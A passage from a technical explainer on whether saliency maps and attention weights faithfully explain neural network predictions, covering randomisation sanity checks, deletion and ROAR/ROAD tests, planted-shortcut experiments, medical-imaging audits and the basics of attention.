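The two rows of gradients have a correlation of 0. The two rows of products have a rank correlation of 0.2, but their absolute values have a rank correlation of exactly 1 because they are the pixel values in both rows. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied real images by random vectors. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most pixels were zero, as in images of digits on a black background. A heat map of absolute values therefore shows the part of the product that changes least.

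### Shuffling the labels

The label test compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and the other on randomly shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Adebayo and colleagues trained their digit and clothing networks until they got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled training labels right, but these networks did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method gives similar maps for both networks, its maps explain nothing about how the pictures relate to their labels.

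When the network was trained on shuffled labels, maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but the map for a picture of a 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily take it as evidence that the network had learned the shape of a 0.

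### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in brightness, and it needs no network, training or classes. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector would also mark the pomeranian's eyes, nose and outline. Anyone who already knows that the network classified the photograph as a pomeranian may well read those lines as the reasons for that classification.

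Convolution can produce edges in a saliency map even without training. The same paper analyses a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which neighbouring filter positions are active. The gradients are equal across a uniform region because the same positions are active around every pixel, but they can change at an edge, where different positions are active.

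A saliency map can highlight an edge even if the network is untrained. For example, suppose a filter with two arbitrary weights, −1 and 3, slides along a row of pixels with values 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1. Its response is 10 on the bright half, 2 on the dark half, and −2 where it straddles the edge, so the ReLU blocks it only there. The gradients of the summed output with respect to the six inner pixels are 2, 2, 3, −1, 2 and 2, so the two pixels beside the edge stand out.

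### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a network with random weights and one convolutional layer. They proved that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, regardless of which class logit it starts from. In the same network, the plain gradient gives random noise.

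The proof relies on the fact that only active filters pass a signal back. A filter is active on a patch of the image only if its response there is positive, so active filters resemble the patch at least slightly. Each one adds a copy of its weights to the map, scaled by a weight from the layer above. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so every remaining copy has a positive sign. The differences between these copies average out, leaving their common part, which is the patch itself. With the plain gradient, about half the copies have a negative sign, so the common part cancels.

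Suppose the patch is two pixels, (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Let the network contain each filter twice, once with a weight of +1 in the layer above and once with −1. The plain gradient is then

$$(1,1) - (1,1) + (1,-1) - (1,-1) = (0,0)$$

while Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive terms:

$$(1,1) + (1,-1) = (2,0)$$

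This is the original patch at twice the brightness. A different class would have different weights in the layer above, but in a large random network about half of them would still be positive, so the result would be much the same.

Small filters make the reconstruction easy. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. The proof does not apply directly to trained networks, whose filters cover only a small range of patterns. But in a trained VGG-16, they too found that the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed between classes.

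A different mechanism affects several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that send a modified signal backwards instead of the gradient. All except DeepLIFT gave maps that were largely independent of the later layers. Many of these methods pass on only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a non-negative matrix at each layer. Repeated multiplication by such matrices turns every starting vector towards the same direction.

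For example, suppose each of two units keeps two thirds of its relevance at every layer and gives one third to the other. A signal for "cat" that starts as (1, 0) becomes about (0.52, 0.48) after three layers, and a signal for "dog" that starts as (0, 1) becomes about (0.48, 0.52). The two maps would be almost identical. The form of relevance propagation that matches gradient times input keeps negative contributions and avoids this problem.

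### Can a faithful map fail the test?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with conflicting evidence. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients in a test that randomised the network's weights, but clearly better in a deletion test that blurred regions instead of removing them. Binder and colleagues averaged these results over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, so a few odd pictures cannot explain the conflict.

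They argue that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM is a product of two factors, one of which is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in the same patch of two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about 0. If both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.001, the factor is about 0.01, so the maps count as almost completely different. A program that drew fresh random numbers each time, without using the network, would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the gradients' success on the test may be unrelated to what the network learned.

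Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers as trained, and much of a map's pattern comes from them. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different sets of random numbers. Maps from relevance propagation still marked the outlines of a fish and of fingers, and still showed the lake, skin and grass as unimportant.

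Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times those in the other. By a theorem in the same paper, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is only about 3 per cent. Skip connections preserve still more, because they carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Randomising a layer of ResNet-34 left the logits correlated with the original ones, so the predictions themselves had changed only partly.

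These arguments explain why a faithful map might change only moderately while the lower layers are still trained, but they are less convincing as a defence of Guided Backpropagation. Its map for the bone X-ray looked the same when every layer was random, and Sixt and colleagues point out that a method that ignores the last layer cannot explain the prediction faithfully. Guided Backpropagation marks the sharpest details in a photograph, and blurring those probably makes the network perform worse whatever class it predicts, which may explain the method's good deletion results.

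### Other data and revised tests

Some failures depend on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomised an Inception image network and BERT, a text model they had trained to classify sentiment. For images, the SSIM between Integrated Gradients maps from before and after randomisation was about twice as high with multiplication by the input as without it. For text, the median similarity was close to zero either way.

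The difference arises because a word's attribution is a sum over the many numbers in its vector. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, leaving no visible trace of the input. The experiments used only ten examples of each kind, but they give good reason not to assume that a conclusion about photographs also holds for text.

Binder and colleagues also cite two earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that Integrated Gradients passes if one compares signed scores, which fits the rank correlations above. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that some methods seem to fail because of the task the experimenters chose, not because they ignore the weights.

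Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test itself. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and the largest SSIM gap between methods on VGG-16 narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34. Their Efficient version does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and records how much more complex the map becomes:

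$$\text{score} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. Entropy is higher when the scores spread evenly over more bins. If the original map's scores fall equally into two bins and the random network's fall equally into four, the entropy doubles from log 2 to log 4 and the score is 1.

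The Efficient version ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. However, a histogram does not record where the scores lie in the image, so a map could still score 0, the value for no change, even if every highlight had moved. Purely random attributions should rank last, but they did not always do so. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1. Their versions mostly scored higher than the original, but none scored above 0.74.

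### What passing and failing establish

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. Plain gradients pass, but the pixels they mark may or may not be the ones the network uses.

If a method gives the same map for a trained network and one whose weights are all random, the map contains nothing that training added. That makes it unsuitable for debugging the network or finding shortcuts the network has learned, though it may still show the edges in the image well.

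The results between these extremes are hard to interpret. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tried pass by that standard, including Guided Backpropagation, because every method's maps changed to some degree. To fail a method whose maps change only a little, we have to decide how much change is enough, and that again depends on the measure of similarity.

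Researchers now tend to treat the test as one measure among many. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of faithfulness, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the Efficient version to classifiers of remote-sensing images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for randomising layers from the top down, from the bottom up and individually. The correlation with the original map was 0.30 or lower in every case except one, where randomising a single layer left it at 0.92. Using only one version of the test could therefore have been misleading.

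Some new methods are published without a randomisation test. In their 2026 paper on SplitCAM, Zimmermann and Loho cite the 2018 tests, but their main comparison uses five measures of faithfulness, localisation and robustness, none of which involves randomising the network. Guided Backpropagation was one of the strongest existing methods in that comparison. On ResNet18, it beat every other method, including SplitCAM, on how far the logit fell as the top 20 per cent of pixels were removed.

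## Do saliency maps mark the pixels the network uses?

A saliency map can depend on the trained weights and still mark pixels that barely affect the prediction. Deletion tests can check for this, but their results depend heavily on what replaces the missing pixels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, the deletion test usually produces a curve. A program ranks the pixels by their scores, blacks out the top 5 per cent, records the probability of the predicted class, blacks out the next 5 per cent, and continues until no picture is left. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, summarise each curve by the area under it:

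$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x \text{ without top } f)\, df, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid \text{top } f \text{ of } x)\, df$$

Here $c$ is the predicted class and $f$ is the fraction of pixels removed or restored. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Suppose the probability of "pomeranian" starts at 0.9, and we remove the pixels a quarter at a time. With map A the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and with map B to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deletion area is 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B, so A does better on deletion.

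A may have fallen so steeply because the removed pixels held the evidence for "pomeranian", or because the network was never trained on photographs with black patches and classifies them poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the damaged ones. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was still there, and the first network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

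The choice of what replaces the removed pixels can change which explanation scores better. Jia and colleagues tested four networks that classify defect patterns on silicon wafers. When they set removed pixels to zero, a transformer explained through its attention weights had a deletion area of 0.211, and three networks explained with Grad-CAM had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. The comparison mixes differences between networks with differences between explanation methods, but it shows that a deletion score means little unless the researcher reports what replaced the removed pixels.

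### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It first computes a saliency map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Finally, it trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that the altered test images resemble those it was trained on, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Under this test, lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method.

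They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and started removing the informative ones.

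The main experiment used ImageNet and two smaller collections, of birds and of food. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and included two controls that know nothing about the network, a random ranking and an edge filter. They also ran the reverse test, in which only the highest-ranked pixels stay. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Ranking | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
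|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 |

In the removal test, the three basic methods did worse than random, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, did far better. So did VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy maps and lowered accuracy to 10.4 per cent.

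The basic methods did poorly partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs in their maps. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute value of the score instead, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

The two columns of the table are also hard to reconcile. For Integrated Gradients, removing the top 90 per cent of pixels and training a network on the bottom tenth gave 68.2 per cent accuracy, while training on only the top tenth gave 70.4 per cent. Both networks did better than one trained on a random tenth. If only the remaining pixel values mattered, it would be odd for the pixels ranked least important to be more useful than randomly chosen ones.

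### Filling the holes from neighbouring pixels

The pattern of holes may reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so ROAR removes it. This leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can tell the side from the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a bad score even though it marked the right pixels.

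To measure this leak, they trained a network on masks of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, without giving it any pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

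$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, and the program solves all the equations together. Suppose a picture has the value 6 everywhere left of a vertical edge and 12 everywhere right of it, and in one row the pixels immediately left and right of the edge are missing. Their values, $a$ and $b$, satisfy $a = 6 + b/6$ and $b = 9 + a/6$, so $a \approx 7.7$ and $b \approx 10.3$. The filled-in pixels preserve the edge but soften it. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

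Neighbour filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with neighbour filling. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, whose masks leaked so much, ranked last of four related methods in one removal order and first in the other with the fixed colour, but first in both with neighbour filling.

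With neighbour filling, saliency methods ranked similarly with and without retraining (the correlation was 0.84 for one order of removing pixels and 0.94 for the other), so ROAD leaves retraining out. Testing one method took about 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

### Testing the data instead of the network

Retraining also produces a different network from the one the map explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original network recognises pomeranians only by their faces, and a map marks exactly the face. A new network trained on images with the faces removed can learn to use the tail and fur, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map looks useless. A map that covers the whole dog would score better, even though the original network never used most of those pixels. Hooker and colleagues expected such redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in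 accuracy once enough pixels were removed, so they tested several levels of removal.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the network. In the paper's example, an image has two independent pixels, and the label equals the first. The map marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others, so removing the marked pixel removes the information about the label only some of the time. A fixed map that marks the first pixel for every network gets a better ROAR score, because removing that pixel always removes the information about the label.

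In real photographs too, the shape of the removed area affects how well retrained networks score. Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs, without using a network to choose what to remove. With half the area gone, retrained networks scored 71.0 per cent when single pixels were removed and 28.2 per cent when a rectangle was. With 90 per cent gone, they scored 62.0 and 5.3 per cent. Removing scattered pixels leaves a coarse version of the bird, whereas a rectangle can cover it completely.

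Compact or blurry maps therefore have an advantage unrelated to the network. Blurring the maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it cannot add information about the network. It also improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81, so filling in the removed pixels more carefully, as ROAD does, does not remove this bias.

This casts doubt on some of the good results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. They did not test Grad-CAM, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that it did well in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 and suggests that its smooth maps may be the reason. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, it performed about as well as Grad-CAM.

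### When the map changes but the prediction does not

A faithful map should not change if the network's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks that differ only in how they encode the picture. They added a constant $m$ to every input and changed the bias $b$ in the first layer to compensate:

$$x_2 = x_1 + m, \qquad b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

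Every unit then receives the same total as before, so the two networks give the same output for every picture.

Suppose a network computes the class score $2x$ from a single pixel $x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. At $x = 0.75$ the score is 1.5. If black is instead encoded as −1 and white as 0, the same pixel has the value −0.25, and adding a bias of 2 to the network keeps the score at 1.5. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input is 1.5 for the first network and −0.5 for the second. The same shade of grey therefore counts for the class in one encoding and against it in the other.

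Kindermans and colleagues found this with a network for handwritten digits. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps under both encodings, but gradient times input gave different ones. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps if the baseline was a black image, because the pixel value for black changes with the encoding, but not if the baseline was always zero. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it was applied to did.

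The constant can also be a picture. Adding a checkerboard to every input made the checkerboard appear in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline tested, including the uniform black one. The constant could even be chosen to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of a digit. A baseline shifted by the same picture would have cancelled the effect. The failure therefore shows how much Integrated Gradients depends on the user's choice of baseline, more than it shows a flaw in the formula.

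Maps can also change when the picture itself changes very slightly. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, cite two studies in which changes too small for a person to see altered saliency maps. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace this sensitivity to curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. For a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, they derive a limit on how far the plain gradient map $\phi$ can move between two nearby pictures:

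$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

When the weights are large or $H$ is strongly curved, a small change in the picture can cause a large change in the map. For example, the function $0.01 \sin(100x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01. It is zero at both $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/100 \approx 0.0314$, but its gradient is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second.

Both gradients are correct at their own points, so instability does not prove that a map is wrong about the network. But a map for one photograph may not hold for another that looks the same. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on deliberately perturbed images, which made the maps steadier when they added noise to the picture. On CIFAR-10, this training lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent and made the maps vary more relative to changes in the network's output. Adding a smoothing step inside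 the network reduced this relative variation only slightly on that dataset.

### What complete attributions cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad group of methods, it is unsafe to read a high score as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed, as people often do. The result covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used attribution method, meet both conditions.

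The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich. Under these conditions, we cannot conclude that a user who sees the attributions can predict how the model would respond to a changed input better than by random guessing, without strong further assumptions about the training algorithm or the data.

For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. Yet raising the input to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.88. The score measures the total change from the baseline, but the user wanted to know how the output would respond to a further change in the input. In a richer set of models, the function can behave in almost any way near the input without affecting that total.

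The paper applies the theorem to two common tasks. One is recourse, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what to change to get a different decision. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature. In both tasks, the methods cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing. Even for very simple models, to which the theorem does not apply, the same methods lead to wrong inferences with significant probability.

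Completeness still holds, so Integrated Gradients correctly divides up the difference between the outputs for the photograph and for the baseline. The conclusion changes if the user knows more about the model, for instance that it is exactly linear. The user can then calculate the slopes from the attributions and the distances from the baseline. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete, but they describe only the effect of very small changes. To find the effect of a larger change, the user can always make it and run the network again, as leave-one-out does.

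### Planted shortcuts

Such an impossibility result rules out a general guarantee, but a method may still work in a particular case. Researchers can check whether it does by planting a shortcut and training a network to use it.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by a language model, describes a small experiment of this kind. One network was trained to tell cats from cars on 300 photographs of each. A second was trained on the same photographs, but with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car photograph. The second network was 98.0 per cent accurate on test pictures with the square and 63.0 per cent accurate without it. The first network scored 83.5 per cent with the square and 86.5 per cent without it, so only the second relied on the square.

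Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the square's location:

| Network | Test pictures | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | With square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | With square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Without square | 56% | 92% |

Both methods revealed the shortcut when it was visible. On clean pictures, Grad-CAM still highlighted the empty corner far more often than the plain gradient did. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is the more reliable detector when the shortcut is missing.

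That may be too generous, because the comparison network had never seen a white square. The experiment therefore cannot show whether maps would highlight the square for a network that has often seen it but learned to ignore it. The false alarms that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found with the hospital tag suggest that they might. A small square also has a definite location where a map's brightest point can fall, unlike the blurred background that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used.

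Birchfield also knew where to look. Someone who suspects that the network relies on the square can check without a map by removing the square, which lowers accuracy from 98 to 63 per cent. Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder and more useful, and participants who had not been warned had trouble doing this in the study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues.

### Audits on medical images

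Doctors may take a bright spot over a tumour on a saliency map as a sign that the network found the tumour. Three audits from 2026 examined such maps in more detail.

Poolpol and colleagues used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 scans, with a random ranking as a control, and removed parts of the image in four ways. Three replaced patches with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patches out of its computation entirely, so there is no unfamiliar hole. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

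| Ranking | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. All three methods clearly beat random with attention masking, but none did with black patches. The patches were darker than anything in the test scans, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Most of the methods highlighted the lesion in an example of a malignant scan, yet their scores differed considerably. The network was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better networks, but the choice of what replaces the deleted pixels could distort any deletion test.

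In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The study used three convolutional networks and 1,345 mammogram views in which a radiologist had outlined a cancer. It compared three methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which blurs one window of the image at a time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion or within 5 millimetres of it in 58 per cent of views of non-dense breasts and 44 per cent of views of dense ones.

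Jaheen also measured how much more saliency per pixel the lesion received than the rest of the breast, on a scale where each extra bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covers 2 per cent of the breast and receives 4 per cent of the saliency, the ratio is about 2, or 1 bit. Every method scored lower in dense breasts, but the cancers there were also of different kinds. Calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps locate poorly, made up 58.7 per cent of lesions in dense breasts and 31.8 per cent in the others. Adjusting for lesion type, size and similar factors shrank the gaps:

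| Method | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Gap after adjustment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only the gap for occlusion remained statistically significant, and it came mostly from one of the three networks. It was no longer significant in a further analysis that adjusted each method separately.

As a control, a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a network also scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the lesions there do stand out less. But the gaps for the saliency methods were larger, and they disappeared when Jaheen replaced the trained weights with random ones. Jaheen then filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the malignancy score with the drop from filling in other regions of the same shape. By this measure, the networks relied less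 on the lesion in dense breasts. A map that misses a tumour may therefore accurately reflect a network that made little use of it. A test based on ROAD supports this reading, since removing the most salient pixels lowered the score more than removing the least salient ones in 94 to 99 per cent of views. The data came from one collection of scanned film, so digital mammograms might give different results.

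The opposite mistake is to assume that a map has become more faithful because it now falls on the tumour. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training. The other had an extra training objective that encourages Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when someone flips or crops the image. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training. Averaged over five splits of the patients, the results were:

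| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of location improved clearly, but the three measures of faithfulness did not improve consistently. One improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because each map explains a different network, and one network may be less affected by missing pixels than the other.

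For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was right 94.9 per cent of the time, but the brightest point of its saliency map fell inside the tumour in only 7.1 per cent of slices. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The network may therefore use pixels outside the tumour, as the map suggests, or the map may mark pixels the network doesn't use. Comparing the map with the tumour outline isn't enough to tell which is true.

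## How are attention weights turned into an explanation?

The network computes attention weights while making its prediction, so unlike a saliency map, they require no extra computation afterward. It scores each position in the text and then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function.

### From scores to a weighted sum

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used this procedure to translate English into French. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. In the new network, each source word $j$ keeps its own hidden state $h_j$. Before producing target word $i$, the network compares its current state $s_{i-1}$ with every $h_j$:

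$$e_{ij} = v^T \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The model learns $W$, $U$ and $v$ during training. The score $e_{ij}$ measures how well source position $j$ matches target position $i$. The attention weight is $\alpha_{ij}$, and the weighted sum $c_i$ helps predict the next French word. This form is called additive attention because it adds the two transformed states. The hidden states also serve as the value vectors.

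Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave these roles to separate vectors. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value vector. To update a position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

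$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, and large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients are tiny and training stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this.

Even in a single layer, a word's attention weight is not the same as its contribution. Suppose a made-up text has three words, "superb but slow", with dot products of 4, 2 and 0. If the keys have four entries, the dot products are divided by 2 to give scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the weighted sum is (1.58, 0.51). "Slow" has little more than a third of the weight of "but", yet it contributes more to the second number (0.27 against 0.24) because its value vector is larger.

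### Why the weights look like importance

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like shares of the credit for a prediction. The model already computes them when it makes the prediction, so they require no extra computation. But because they are never negative, they cannot show that a word counted against a class.

People began reading attention weights as importance in translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and wrote that it shows which source positions mattered more for each target word. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. They ran in the opposite direction for "European Economic Area", which French reverses to "zone économique européenne". When the network produced the "l'" of "l'homme", it put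 weight on both "the" and "man", and the French article does depend on the noun.

These plots covered four sentences. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a conventional word-alignment program on a larger sample. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the highest weight matched the program's alignment 72.5 to 78.0 per cent of the time. For German to English the figure was 14.9 per cent, although the translations were good. In the German sentence plotted in the paper, every weight seemed to be off by one position.

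The paper does not explain the shift, but it notes that each hidden state in such a network carries information about the whole sentence. A neighbouring word's hidden state could therefore hold what the network needs to translate a word. Agreement with a word aligner is in any case a test of plausibility, since the aligner has no information about what the translation network used.

Transformers show a similar gap. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that a translation transformer put much of its attention on uninformative source tokens (words or parts of words). These weights aligned words poorly, but they regulated how much the prediction depended on the source sentence versus the words already translated. A weight can therefore affect the output even when the word it is assigned to does not. Researchers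 have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions.

### What changes in a transformer

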